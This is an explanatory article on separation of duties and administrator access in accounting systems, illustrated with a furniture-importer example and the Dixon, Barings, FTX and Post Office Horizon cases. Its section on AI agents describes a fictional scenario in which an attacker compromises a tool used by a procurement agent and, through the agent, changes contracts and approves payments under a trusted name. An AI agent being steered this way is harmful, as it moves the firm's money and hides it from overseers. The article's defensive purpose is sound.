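# Limiting and independently checking accounts that can change their own financial records

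## How an account can hide what it did in its own records

Internal control is the accountant's term for the procedures that protect an organisation's money and keep its records accurate. One of its basic rules is that a person who can pay money out should not also write, correct and check the record of the payment. If one person does all of this, the books can look normal even after a theft or a mistake. Bookkeepers applied this rule to paper records long before computers. In accounting software, it governs what each login may do, and some logins now belong to programs.

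The word "account" has two meanings in this software. A *user account* is the login that a person or program uses to act in the system. An administrator gives it permissions, such as the right to enter invoices, and the system records each action under its name in the audit log. This log shows who did what and when, and the firm keeps it separately from the financial records. A *ledger account* is a heading in the books, such as cash or freight costs, under which the firm records amounts. The firm also has an account at the bank, which is separate from both. The "cash" ledger account is only the firm's record of what should be in that bank account.

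### Entries, reversals and reconciliation

Most firms keep their books by double entry. They record every transaction in at least two ledger accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in another, and total debits must equal total credits. A debit increases a cost or an asset and reduces a debt; a credit does the opposite. A firm that pays a haulier £500 on the spot debits £500 to freight costs and credits £500 to cash. The record of these debits and credits is called a journal entry.

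Software writes most journal entries automatically when a clerk enters a supplier's invoice or releases a payment. The permission to "post a journal entry" is broader because it lets its holder write an entry by hand, moving an amount between ledger accounts without a corresponding invoice or payment. Firms need this for routine work, such as spreading an annual insurance bill over twelve months or moving a cost recorded under the wrong heading.

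Double-entry bookkeeping is good at catching arithmetic errors. If a clerk types £500 on one side and £50 on the other, the entry does not balance and the software rejects it. But an entry that is false by the same amount on both sides still balances. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) calls for records to be complete, accurate and valid, where "valid" means that each recorded transaction happened, concerned the organisation and followed its procedures. Equal debits and credits are some evidence that records are accurate, but no evidence that they are valid.

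The careful way to correct a wrong entry is to leave it in place and post a reversing entry, a new journal entry with the debits and credits swapped. This cancels the original and keeps both entries visible. Deleting the original produces the same totals, but a later reader can't tell that anything was changed.

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same facts and explaining every difference. A bank reconciliation compares the cash ledger account with the bank's statement. If the ledger shows £2,300 less than the statement, the firm may have recorded a payment on the 31st that the bank processed on the 1st. GAO notes that reconciliation also reveals unauthorised transactions. In accounting software, it typically ends with somebody marking the month as reconciled. A user account can do this even if nobody has read the statement line by line.

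### The four duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person or program can complete a transaction and also conceal it. For money, the division usually has four parts:

- authorising, which is deciding that the firm should pay, and whom;
- holding the asset, which today mostly means control over the bank account;
- recording the transaction in the books;
- reconciling the books with some other record.

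GAO gives nearly the same list, with "reviewing" instead of reconciling, and says the purpose is to reduce the risk of "error, misuse, or fraud". A cashier who takes money but cannot change the books will come up short at the next count, and a bookkeeper who has no access to the money gains nothing by falsifying the books. The danger comes from combining the duties, and accountants call permissions conflicting when together they let one user account carry out an improper transaction and hide it.

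In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed an influential version of the idea for computer systems. They argued that research on data security had served the defence establishment's need for secrecy and neglected the commercial need for data that nobody could improperly change. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their proposal rested on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which users can make only through procedures that keep the data consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does.

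The Oklahoma A&M Board of Regents' *System User Access for Financial Information Systems* sets much the same rule today. It forbids any access that gives one user sole control over a transaction, including disbursements and journal entries. The rule applies across systems as well as within one. This matters because a clerk may enter invoices in the accounting package and release the payments on the bank's website, and the conflict would not be visible in either system alone.

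### £18,400 of freight

For example, a small importer of garden furniture spends about £60,000 a month on hauliers. Its bookkeeper's user account can create a supplier, enter an invoice, release a payment, post a journal entry, and mark a reconciliation complete. These five permissions cover all four duties. Invoices from new suppliers sit in a holding ledger account, "uncoded purchases", until somebody decides what kind of cost they are. Another ledger account, "trade payables", records what the firm owes its suppliers. The bookkeeper pays £18,400 to a haulier that does not exist.

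| Step | Permission | Journal entry | What the books then show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a supplier | None | A new haulier on the supplier list, with bank details that lead to the bookkeeper |
| 2 | Enter an invoice | Debit uncoded purchases £18,400; credit trade payables £18,400 | A debt of £18,400 to the haulier, for something not yet classified |
| 3 | Release a payment | Debit trade payables £18,400; credit cash £18,400 | No debt, and £18,400 less cash |
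| 4 | Post a journal entry | Debit freight costs £18,400; credit uncoded purchases £18,400 | An ordinary freight cost of £18,400 |
| 5 | Mark a reconciliation complete | None | A month in which cash agrees with the bank |

Uncoded purchases and trade payables have each gone up by £18,400 and come down again. Freight costs are now £18,400 higher and cash is £18,400 lower. Profit is also £18,400 lower, as it would be if a lorry had really carried furniture.

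The first three permissions are enough to take the money, and the other two make the theft look routine in the records. Step 4 moves the sum from a holding ledger account, where a leftover balance would raise questions, to one full of similar bills. The benefit of step 5 is less obvious, because the bank statement and the cash ledger account both show £18,400 going out and the bookkeeper does not have to falsify any figures. Step 5 helps the thief because nobody else goes through the statement and asks who the haulier is. Comparing freight costs with the warehouse's delivery notes would reveal an £18,400 discrepancy, but nobody at the firm does this.

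Fraud examiners would class this as a billing scheme run through a shell company. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases reported by the people who investigated them. Billing schemes appeared in 21% of these cases, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median duration of 14 months. They appeared in 28% of cases where the victim had fewer than 100 employees, compared with 18% of cases at larger organisations. A quarter of billing schemes cost the victim $20,000 or less, so a single payment of £18,400 is modest but not unusual. The median duration suggests that few offenders stop after one payment.

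Real perpetrators also use these methods of hiding, though less often than they fake physical documents, which happened in 39% of cases across all types of fraud in the survey. They created false transactions in the accounting system in 19% of cases, wrote false journal entries in 9% and forced or altered reconciliations in 7%. These shares may well be too low for the kind of fraud in the example, because ACFE can only count cases that somebody caught, and a theft that leaves normal-looking books could easily go undetected.

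### The same five steps without a thief

Suppose instead that the bookkeeper is honest and the haulier exists. The haulier is on the supplier list as "T. Marsh". Its invoice for £18,400 arrives, and she pays it. Two weeks later, a second copy arrives with the letterhead "Marsh Haulage Ltd". She searches for that name, finds nothing and creates a new supplier. She then enters the invoice again. If the software checks for repeated invoice numbers only within each supplier's record, it gives no warning. She releases the payment, moves the cost to freight and marks the month complete because the bank and the ledger agree.

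The duplicate payment has gone through every row of the table. A real firm now has the money and would probably return it, but someone has to know to ask. If the bookkeeper discovers the duplicate in the spring, the same permissions let her either correct it visibly or say nothing. A colleague who asks to see a delivery note before the payment goes out would stop both the mistake and the theft, without having to judge anyone's honesty.

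### Preventing and detecting

That colleague is a preventive control, which stops an improper transaction before it happens. A software setting could do something similar by blocking the user account that created a supplier from releasing money to it. Detective controls find the problem afterwards, in time for somebody to correct it. For example, the owner of the furniture firm might read a monthly list of new suppliers, taken straight from the system, and call any she has not heard of.

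GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, on the grounds that it generally costs less and works well against fraud and improper payments. Managers who cannot put a preventive control in place should strengthen and speed up detection. A check made after the event to make up for the lack of a proper division of duties is called a compensating control. Speed matters because losses grow over time. In the ACFE cases, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1.115 million for those that ran for more than five years.

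Sage Intacct's *Segregation of duties and access security*, a help page for users of its accounting software, says that many organisations have too few finance staff to divide duties through access alone. It also says that they rely too heavily on access controls, when reports and monitoring often work well in small and medium-sized firms. The company has some interest in this view because its customers receive audit findings about permissions, but the view is hard to dispute for an office of two people. However, someone independent of the user account being checked has to operate these detective controls. The furniture firm already has one, the bank reconciliation, but has assigned it to the user account it is supposed to check.

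Two employees can defeat the division of duties by colluding, as GAO concedes, but a would-be thief still has to find an accomplice.

### When the user account belongs to an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through connected systems. It usually consists of the model, external tools and data sources, a memory and some means of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In a finance office, an agent might read an invoice from an inbox, work out what it is for and enter it in the accounting package. It does this under a user account, which can be given the same five permissions.

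A team can end up granting all five permissions without being reckless, because the agent must stop and wait for a person wherever it lacks one. An agent that cannot create suppliers halts at the first invoice from a new haulier. One that cannot post journal entries leaves uncoded purchases for someone to clear by hand, which is the work the firm wanted to be rid of. Narrower permissions also take effort to design, and Sage Intacct warns that they can be very complex to get right from the start. It is easier to connect the agent through the bookkeeper's own login, which already has all five permissions.

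The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's name.

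The case is fictional and its attacker is an outsider, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen or how agents behave without outside interference. But the mechanism does not require an attacker. The Marsh invoice would go out twice if an agent merely failed to notice that two names belong to one firm, and the agent may make the same mistake on every invoice in the batch.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Releasing payments to suppliers hardly fits that description. If a firm still lets an agent run the whole payment cycle, including reconciliation, the first person to read the bank statement may be the outside accountant at year-end.

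## Finding and separating permissions that conflict

The furniture importer's bookkeeper could pay a haulier that did not exist because her user account held five permissions that should be divided among different people. To divide them, the owner has to know who can do what, and the accounting package's list of users shows only part of this. The owner has to list every way a user account can change a record, combine each person's permissions across systems and mark the pairs that conflict. Then she can assign the two permissions in each pair to different people.

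### Listing and combining permissions

Screens are a good place to start looking for conflicts, because each permission on the user list usually opens one. But a record can also change without anyone opening the screen meant for it.

| Way to change a record | Example at the importer | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | The form for entering an invoice | What the user list shows |
| Interfaces | A spreadsheet of invoices that the package imports | Entering hundreds of invoices without opening the form |
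| Batch jobs | A program that pays every invoice due that night | Releasing payments, for anyone who can edit the program or its list |
| Supplier data | The bank details of an existing haulier | Sending a genuine payment to the wrong place |
| Approval limits | The sum above which the owner must approve a payment | Cutting the owner out by raising the limit |
| Reconciliation rules | A setting that accepts any difference under £50 | Reconciling items that nobody has looked at |

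The last three rows are easy to leave out because none of them moves money. Suppose the owner has to approve every payment above £10,000. Someone who can edit that limit can raise it to £20,000, release £18,400 to the invented haulier and put the limit back the same afternoon.

Once she has the list, the owner sorts it by person. The bookkeeper has one login in the accounting package and another on the bank's website, so the owner combines the permissions from both. Many packages grant permissions in bundles called roles, such as "accounts clerk". One role may include another, so the owner needs the permissions themselves, not just the role names. Programs have logins too, and whoever can edit the nightly payment program can in effect release payments.

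If the owner compiles the list only from the firm's own records, she will miss whatever an employee has kept out of them. Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, missed a bank account for two decades. The city's comptroller, Rita Crundwell, admitted in her *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office that she had opened it in the city's name on 18 December 1990. Only she controlled the account, and she did not tell the city it existed.

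Crundwell moved tax revenue into one of the city's real bank accounts, the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote cheques on that fund to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer and deposited them in the secret bank account. On 8 September 2009 she moved $350,000 this way and forged an invoice for a sewer project to explain it. The same day she transferred $225,000 of it to her horse business to cover a cheque for a quarter horse. By her arrest in April 2012 she had taken $53,740,394.

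Rita Crundwell's job as Dixon's comptroller let her hide both the payments and their effect on the budget. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she forged 159 invoices from the State of Illinois to show the city's auditors. She told officials the city was short of money because the state paid late. She also collected the city's mail so nobody else saw the secret bank account's statements. The thefts grew from $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008.

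In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks' holiday. The employee who stood in for her asked for all the city's bank statements, found the secret account in them and told the mayor, who had never heard of it. The mayor went to the authorities, and a judge later sentenced Crundwell to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

The importer's owner can also ask the bank at any time for a list of every bank account in the firm's name. This would have worked in Dixon, where the secret bank account ended up at the same bank as the Capital Development Fund. It would not reveal an account at a bank the owner has no reason to contact.

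### Marking the conflicts

Five permissions make ten pairs. For each pair, the owner asks whether one person holding both could make an improper payment or hide a loss. Auditors call the grid of answers a conflict matrix.

| | Supplier | Invoice | Payment | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoice** | Conflict | | | |
| **Payment** | Conflict | Conflict | | |
| **Journal** | No conflict | No conflict | Conflict | |
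| **Reconciliation** | No conflict | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

Someone who can create suppliers and enter invoices can trick an honest colleague into paying a false bill, because the invoice matches a supplier on the list. Someone who can create suppliers and release payments may not need an invoice if the software allows deposits to suppliers. Someone who can enter invoices and release payments can enter a real bill twice and pay it both times.

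The other three conflicts are mainly about concealment. A person who releases payments and posts journal entries can move the cost to a ledger account where it will not stand out. One who releases payments and reconciles the bank account is checking her own payments. One who posts journal entries and reconciles the bank account can hide missing cash without any permission to release payments, by posting an entry that makes the books match the bank statement and then marking them as reconciled.

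The owner leaves four pairs unmarked because someone holding both permissions cannot get money out unless somebody else releases it. This judgement depends on what each permission includes. If "create a supplier" also allows changes to an existing supplier's bank details, combining it with reconciliation looks much riskier. Someone with both permissions could put her own bank details on a real haulier's record, wait for a colleague to pay a genuine invoice, and ignore the payment when she reconciled the month. A careful owner would mark that pair as a seventh conflict.

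She could mark all ten, but then she would need five people.

### Dividing the work among three people

The matrix is easier to use as a graph in which each permission is a dot and a line joins every pair that conflicts. The owner has to assign the permissions so that nobody receives two joined by a line.

Supplier, invoice and payment form a triangle, because each conflicts with the other two. Three dots that all conflict need three people, so no division between two will work. Payment, journal and reconciliation form another triangle. Payment is in both, and conflicts with everything else, so the person who releases payments can have no other permission on the list. The remaining four go to two people:

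- One enters invoices and posts journal entries.
- Another releases payments.
- A third creates suppliers and reconciles the bank.

None of the six conflicts falls within one person's share, so three people are enough. The only other way to divide the permissions among three people is to pair suppliers with journal entries and invoices with reconciliation. If the owner has marked supplier–reconciliation as a seventh conflict, she has to use this second division.

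A thief who can create the supplier now needs one colleague to enter the invented haulier's invoice and another to release the money. Either colleague might ask for a delivery note. They might also process the invoice or payment without checking, or join the fraud, and neither the matrix nor the graph can prevent that. The separation also requires that the three user accounts belong to three different people who don't share their passwords.

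### Barings: a conflict that nobody divided

In 1992, Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. He also ran the subsidiary's back office, which settled and recorded the trades. Barings knew about this conflict, which helped to destroy the bank. Leeson's position resembled holding both the payment and journal permissions at the importer, but involved far larger sums.

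According to *The Role of the Regulators in the Collapse of Barings*, the bank's most senior executive in Singapore wrote to London on 25 March 1992 with concerns about the structure Barings was setting up in Singapore. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office. When he presented the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to Parliament, Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised its findings and said that Barings had not acted on this recommendation (Hansard, 1995).

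Leeson was betting on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, while his managers believed he was profiting at little risk from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Because he controlled the back office, he could change the number and details of his trades after making them and put the losses in secret trading accounts, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). One was an account for errors, numbered 88888. The Independent reported that he set its positions against those of a Barings client, which reduced the cash deposit the Singapore exchange calculated for the client.

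| Date | Total hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | More than £20 million |
| End of 1994 | More than £200 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
| After closing all positions | £927 million |

The loss for 1994 alone was £185 million, but the bank's draft accounts for that year showed a profit of £102 million. London kept sending money to Singapore to cover the trades. Nobody in London independently checked the requests or compared them with any known trading position. A comparison should have shown that the supporting information was meaningless.

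In February 1995, two colleagues arranged to see Leeson about some discrepancies. He made an excuse, left the office and did not come back, according to *Why your organization could be the next Barings Bank*. Administrators took over Barings on 26 February.

Leeson declined to take part in the inquiry, which also could not obtain every document it wanted from Singapore. It therefore could not establish his motives or whether he acted alone. His solicitors called its conclusions inaccurate in various respects but gave no details. Leeson's double role is much less uncertain, since the bank's own auditors had objected to it.

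Separating trading from settlement in 1994 might have saved Barings. The group had about £350 million of capital, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought it might have survived the loss as it stood at the end of that year. About three-quarters of the eventual £827 million loss came afterwards. But Leeson might easily have overruled a new back-office manager who reported to him, so the settlement staff needed a different boss as well as different logins.

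### When there are only two employees

Many firms do not have three people to spare. Suppose the importer has only the bookkeeper and a warehouse manager. However they divide the five permissions, each triangle will have at least two corners held by the same person. The triangles share no line, so at least two conflicts must remain.

The firm can choose which two conflicts remain. If the warehouse manager releases payments and the bookkeeper does everything else, they are supplier–invoice and journal–reconciliation. That is a reasonable choice, because the manager knows which lorries came and can refuse to pay for one that didn't. The bookkeeper can no longer send money out by herself, but she can still invent a haulier and hope he doesn't check, or hide an error in the books.

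Each conflict that remains needs its own compensating control. For the supplier–invoice conflict, the owner can phone every new supplier, using a number that did not come from the bookkeeper. For the journal–reconciliation conflict, she can get the statement directly from the bank and compare it with a list of the month's manual journal entries.

Better still, the owner could take over creating suppliers and reconciling the bank. The firm would then have three people and could divide the duties fully. This would take her a few minutes for each new supplier and some hours a month. It is also less of a worry if she holds both of these duties, because the money is hers. If she is one of the two people in the office, an outside accountant could do the reconciliation every month instead of seeing the books once a year.

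Compulsory leave is another compensating control that is practical for a small office, but the Dixon case supports it only if the stand-in sees all the statements. When Crundwell went on holiday, she had a relative or another employee collect the post and set aside her letters, including the secret statements. The fraud came to light when a stand-in asked for all the statements. The importer's warehouse manager would likewise need to take over the whole job during the bookkeeper's holiday and get the statements from the bank himself.

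### The Clark–Wilson model

Clark and Wilson's 1987 integrity model specifies more exactly what the software should enforce and what people have to check. It covers protected records, such as the ledger and the supplier list, and the procedures for changing them, called well-formed transactions.

The model has nine rules. People apply the certification rules, marked C, by examining something and vouching for it, and the system applies the enforcement rules, marked E, every time someone uses it.

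| Rule | Requirement | At the importer |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Checking procedures must correctly confirm that the protected records are valid | A program totals the debits and credits |
| C2 | Someone certifies that each procedure keeps records valid, and lists the records it may change | An accountant tests the invoice procedure |
| C3 | Someone certifies that the list of users and procedures in E2 separates duties | The owner compares it with the conflict matrix |
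| C4 | Each procedure writes to a log that users can only add to, with enough detail to reconstruct what happened | The log keeps the old and new bank details of a supplier |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in outside data must turn it into a valid record or reject it | The import refuses an invoice with no supplier number |
| E1 | Only certified procedures can change protected records | Nobody edits the ledger with a database tool |
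| E2 | The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which records, and allows nothing else | The bookkeeper may enter invoices but not release payments |
| E3 | The system confirms each user's identity | Everyone has a separate password |
| E4 | Only those who certify a procedure may change the lists for it, and they may not run it | The consultant who sets up the payment procedure cannot pay anyone |

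E2 lets each user run only specified procedures on specified records. This is narrower than permission to "edit the ledger", which would let a bookkeeper change it in any way she liked. E4 separates the people who certify procedures from the people who run them. Without E4, the bookkeeper could approve a faulty payment procedure and then use it, or add herself to the list of people who may release payments. An administrator who can bypass the procedures is not bound by most of these rules.

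The invented haulier's invoice has a supplier number and every journal entry balances, which shows why the model needs separation of duties as well as good procedures. As Clark and Wilson put it in a passage quoted by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, "computers do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world". Well-formed transactions keep the records consistent with each other, but the model relies on different people doing different parts of the job to keep the records consistent with the world.

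A procedure can still require more evidence. Firms can set up Sage Intacct so that a sales invoice must refer to a sales order. The importer could similarly require a delivery note number on every freight invoice, which would help as long as the bookkeeper could not also create delivery notes.

### Static and dynamic separation

The importer's division among three people is an example of static separation, in which the firm decides in advance who may hold which permissions. It is easy to inspect because a list of users and their permissions on any given day shows whether anyone holds two that conflict.

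But permissions change, and Li and colleagues describe how a user called Bob could take advantage of that. Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. The firm then takes that permission away and lets him authorise payments, and he authorises payment for his own order. He never held both permissions at once. In a small office, this could easily happen when someone covers for a sick colleague.

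To prevent it, the firm can cancel or reassign Bob's open orders before it changes his permissions, or keep a history of who handled them. The Oklahoma A&M Board of Regents requires a log of every change to users' access and who made it. A reviewer could find the change to Bob's access in such a log, though perhaps only after the payment had gone out.

Dynamic separation applies such a history to every transaction. Two clerks may both have permission to enter invoices and release payments, but the software stops either of them from doing both for the same invoice. They can swap roles on the next invoice, which suits offices where people cover for each other. Two people are enough for an invoice from an existing supplier, but an invoice from a new supplier still needs three, because adding the supplier, entering the invoice and releasing the payment must each be done by a different person.

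The software has to recognise when two actions belong to the same transaction. This is simple for an invoice and its payment, which share a reference number, but the journal entry that moves £18,400 to freight costs may not have one. The software would also treat the two copies of the Marsh invoice as separate transactions, so a clerk could enter one and pay the other. Reconciliation is awkward too because it covers a whole month, so anyone who had released even one payment in that time could not do it. It makes more sense to assign reconciliation permanently to one person.

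Some products use the word "dynamic" for something weaker. Sybase, a database software maker, distinguishes between roles that are exclusive for "membership", which one user cannot hold together, and roles that are exclusive for "activation", which one user can hold but not activate at the same time. The American standard for role-based access calls the activation rule dynamic separation of duty. Li and colleagues point out that a user can get around the activation rule by doing the first half of a task in one session, logging out, and doing the second half in another.

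### Why large systems are hard to check

The importer's owner can check five permissions by eye. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, and studied how much computation checking such a system would take.

They define a separation policy by a set of *n* permissions and a number *k*, the fewest people who should be able to complete a task that needs all of those permissions. The system is safe if, for every choice of *k* − 1 users,

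perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

The policy requires that no group of *k* − 1 users hold all *n* permissions between them. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but they can together, which breaks a policy that requires three people.

If a policy requires two people, the computer only has to check whether any single user holds every permission. If it requires three, a straightforward check has to try every pair of users, and the European bank has about 800 million pairs. If it requires four, the check has to try more than 10 trillion groups of three.

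Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. This means a breach is easy to confirm once somebody identifies the users involved, but no known method can quickly rule out a breach in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

As a shortcut, firms usually declare certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, a guide to its access-management product midPoint, describes this as the simplest way the product works. midPoint can refuse to give a user both roles, or ask for an extra approval first. A computer can quickly check whether any current user holds both roles in an excluded pair.

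Telling whether the exclusions achieve their purpose is much harder. Suppose the importer grows and makes "invoice clerk" and "payments clerk" exclusive. A year later, someone adds permission to release payments to the "office manager" role. An invoice clerk who is also office manager can now do both jobs without breaking any exclusion. Li and colleagues showed that checking for such gaps is coNP-complete even when every exclusion covers just two roles and the policy requires just two people. Their proof puts each permission in three roles, so a user can collect the full set in many ways.

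If each sensitive permission belongs to a single role, a two-person policy is easy to check, because the firm only has to see whether any two of the necessary roles exclude each other. A three-person policy is also easy to check, but a four-person policy is hard again. The proof uses the same kind of graph as the importer's, with a dot for each role and a line joining each pair of exclusive roles. The four-person policy fails if three people can fill all the roles without breaking an exclusion. If each person is a colour, checking this means finding out whether the dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, which is a well-known hard problem.

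The owner solved a small version of this problem when she divided the work. Five permissions can be assigned to three people in 243 ways, and she could have checked them all in an afternoon. With 1,300 roles and three people, the number of ways has 621 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

These results describe the worst case, and real systems may be easier to check. Li and colleagues show how to translate the check on exclusions into a standard logic problem that existing programs can solve efficiently in most cases. The firm has to repeat the check only when a role's contents change, not each time an employee joins.

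Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that checking the safety of attribute-based access control, a newer way of controlling access, is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm was much faster than trying every possibility, but real-world examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed it close to its worst case. The rules that firms write to separate duties may therefore be among the harder ones to check.

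## Restricting and reviewing administrator access

Three people at the furniture importer now share the five permissions, and none of them can pay a fictitious haulier alone. But anyone who can change those permissions can undo that division. In a small firm, the person who set them up is often an outside consultant who installed the accounting package and kept a login in case of trouble. His login has privileged access, the right to change data, settings or other users' permissions outside the ordinary screens. The owner may have left him out of her conflict matrix because he never enters an invoice or releases a payment.

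### Getting round a division of duties

The package keeps its records in a database. When a clerk changes a haulier's bank details on the form, the package checks her permission, saves the new details and adds a line to the audit log. The consultant can open the database with a separate tool and type new bank details straight into the list of suppliers. This bypasses the package, so it does not check his permission. If only the package writes to the audit log, the log will not record the change. He could also delete both sides of an old journal entry, and the books would still balance.

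An administrator who can grant roles can make improper payments without direct access to the database. He can give himself permission to enter invoices and release payments on Monday, pay a haulier's invoice on Tuesday and remove both permissions on Wednesday. He can also create user accounts for employees who do not exist and log in as each of them, which gets around a rule that three different people must handle a new supplier's invoice.

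An administrator can also switch off a rule, such as the one that stops a clerk from paying an invoice she entered. Exempting a single user is harder to notice than switching the rule off for everyone, because the rule still works when anyone else tests it.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had an exemption of this kind. In court complaints the following month, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged that FTX had exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm owned mostly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, from risk controls that bound other customers. They also alleged that features in the exchange's code let Alameda run up an almost unlimited debt, funded with other customers' money. A list of people allowed to withdraw customers' money would not have revealed this, because the permission was a setting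 on a customer's trading account. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

A firm needs administrators because somebody has to repair the database when a payment run stops halfway. It can limit how many people have administrator rights and for how long, and have someone else review what they did.

### Horizon and its auditors

The British Post Office did little of this with Horizon, the till and accounting software it introduced across its branches in 2000 and moved online in 2010. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, ran the system, and subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to use it. Hundreds of them later sued the Post Office in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) in that case describes how subpostmasters counted their branch's cash and stock every four or five weeks, and Horizon compared the count with its own record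 of what should be there. If the branch was short, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference, so an entry that somebody else made in the branch's records could become the subpostmaster's debt.

Ernst & Young examined privileged access while auditing the Post Office's annual accounts. Its *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011) covers both Horizon and POLSAP, the Post Office's central accounting system. The date on the published copy has no day, so it may be a draft. The auditors found failures in nearly every control that firms normally apply to administrators.

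### Controls on administrators

The first control is an inventory of every person and program with privileged access. It should include the software supplier's support staff, anyone who can release a new version of the software, and programs with their own logins, including AI agents. Ernst & Young found 122 user accounts that could release changes to the software on branch counters and 114 that could release changes to the central systems. They sampled 25 accounts and judged that 11 should not have had this access, including nine that belonged to people who had left Fujitsu.

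Each administrator also needs a personal login. If several people share one, the log may show that "SYSTEM" changed a record but not who was using the login. At Fujitsu, four of the 12 members of a database team knew the password to a powerful login named "SYSTEM" on the database of branch records. Ten members of another team knew the administrator password for the server that controlled access to Horizon. Anyone who leaves a team can keep using a shared password until somebody changes it.

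The next step is to replace standing rights with temporary ones. An administrator asks for access and names the problem that needs fixing. A second person approves the request, and the system grants the rights for perhaps two hours and withdraws them automatically. On POLSAP, eight user accounts had standing rights to do anything, including processing and approving financial transactions. Ernst & Young advised the Post Office to allow such access only when someone needed it.

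The difference in exposure is easy to calculate. Suppose a larger company has 12 administrators whose rights never lapse. Over 90 days they hold

12 × 90 × 24 = 25,920 hours of access.

If the company instead makes 30 emergency grants of two hours each, the total is

30 × 2 = 60 hours,

or one 432nd as much. The first figure may seem inflated, because nobody works around the clock. Counting only eight-hour weekdays, of which there are about 64 in the period, brings it down to 6,144 hours. That is still about a hundred times as much as the emergency grants, and a thief with a stolen password can use it at night and at weekends.

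These totals measure how long administrators have access, and the harm they can do does not shrink in proportion. An administrator could still pay £18,400 to an invented haulier within two hours. The greater benefit may be that someone can read 30 grants, each with a name and a reason, and ask about any that look odd. The 60 hours also exclude the people who can issue the grants, because their power to do so never lapses.

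Emergency access has to work even when the system for approving requests is down. A common arrangement is to seal the password to a powerful login and require two people to open it. Opening it alerts a manager, who later changes the password and checks what the administrator did against the problem that needed fixing. If this is quicker than making an ordinary request, staff will soon use it for work that isn't urgent.

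The paperwork for an urgent change is also easy to leave until later. Fujitsu had a form for remote changes to branch data, but Fraser found that staff completed a significant share of these forms after making the change. In many cases, the person who raised the form was also supposed to monitor the work.

A session record shows what an administrator did while he had access. It should contain each command or the old and new values of whatever he changed, and the firm should keep it where he cannot edit it, preferably in a log built to reveal tampering. Fujitsu had no logs of its privileged users' activity on Horizon before 2009. From then until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off. Those times would show how long an engineer had been in the system, but not whether he had read a record or changed it. Even after July 2015 the logs contained too little to be useful evidence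 of remote access, according to the IT experts for both sides in the court case.

Someone who neither holds the access nor grants it should review both the list of administrators and the session records. In 2011 nobody periodically reviewed who had access to POLSAP or Horizon's central systems, and nobody monitored the use of privileged access to Horizon. Ernst & Young also looked at 25 cases in which POLSAP users had received new rights. In 14 of them, the manager who confirmed that the rights were appropriate could grant rights himself.

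### What a quarterly review misses

Firms often review access every three months. Someone prints a list of users and their rights, and managers mark the rights that should be removed. This catches rights that people have kept for years without needing them. It would miss a consultant who gave himself two permissions on a Monday between reviews and removed them that Wednesday, because the January and April lists would be identical. A log of every change to users' rights would show both changes, if he could not edit it.

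Checking the list is also a slow way to find logins that belong to people who have left. If the firm closes these logins only at the quarterly review, and people leave at random times, each login stays open for 45 days on average. The list also doesn't show what people did with their access. An administrator who needs database access for his job will pass every review, even if he used it last month to change a supplier's bank details.

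Reviews also tend to become routine. A manager can approve all 400 lines on a list in a minute without anyone complaining, but if she removes a right that someone needed, she will hear about it the next morning. She may also not know what access an entry such as "SAP_NEW" grants.

Each month, staff in the Post Office's payroll department produced a 300-page report on unusual payments to the people who ran branches, and somebody signed the front sheet. The amount of checking behind the signature varied from month to month, and auditors from Ernst & Young could not tell how reviewers had chosen which payments to look into. The department was also supposed to check 10% of changes to employees' records, but it had evidence of checking only 33 out of 500 in one month and 24 out of 656 in the next.

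After the auditors complained, the department cut the report to 70 pages, had both the preparer and a manager sign it, and met the 10% target in every sampled month but one. The department had clearly improved, although the summary the manager signed still left out some of the unusual payments. Shortening the report and having an outsider check the reviews both seem to help.

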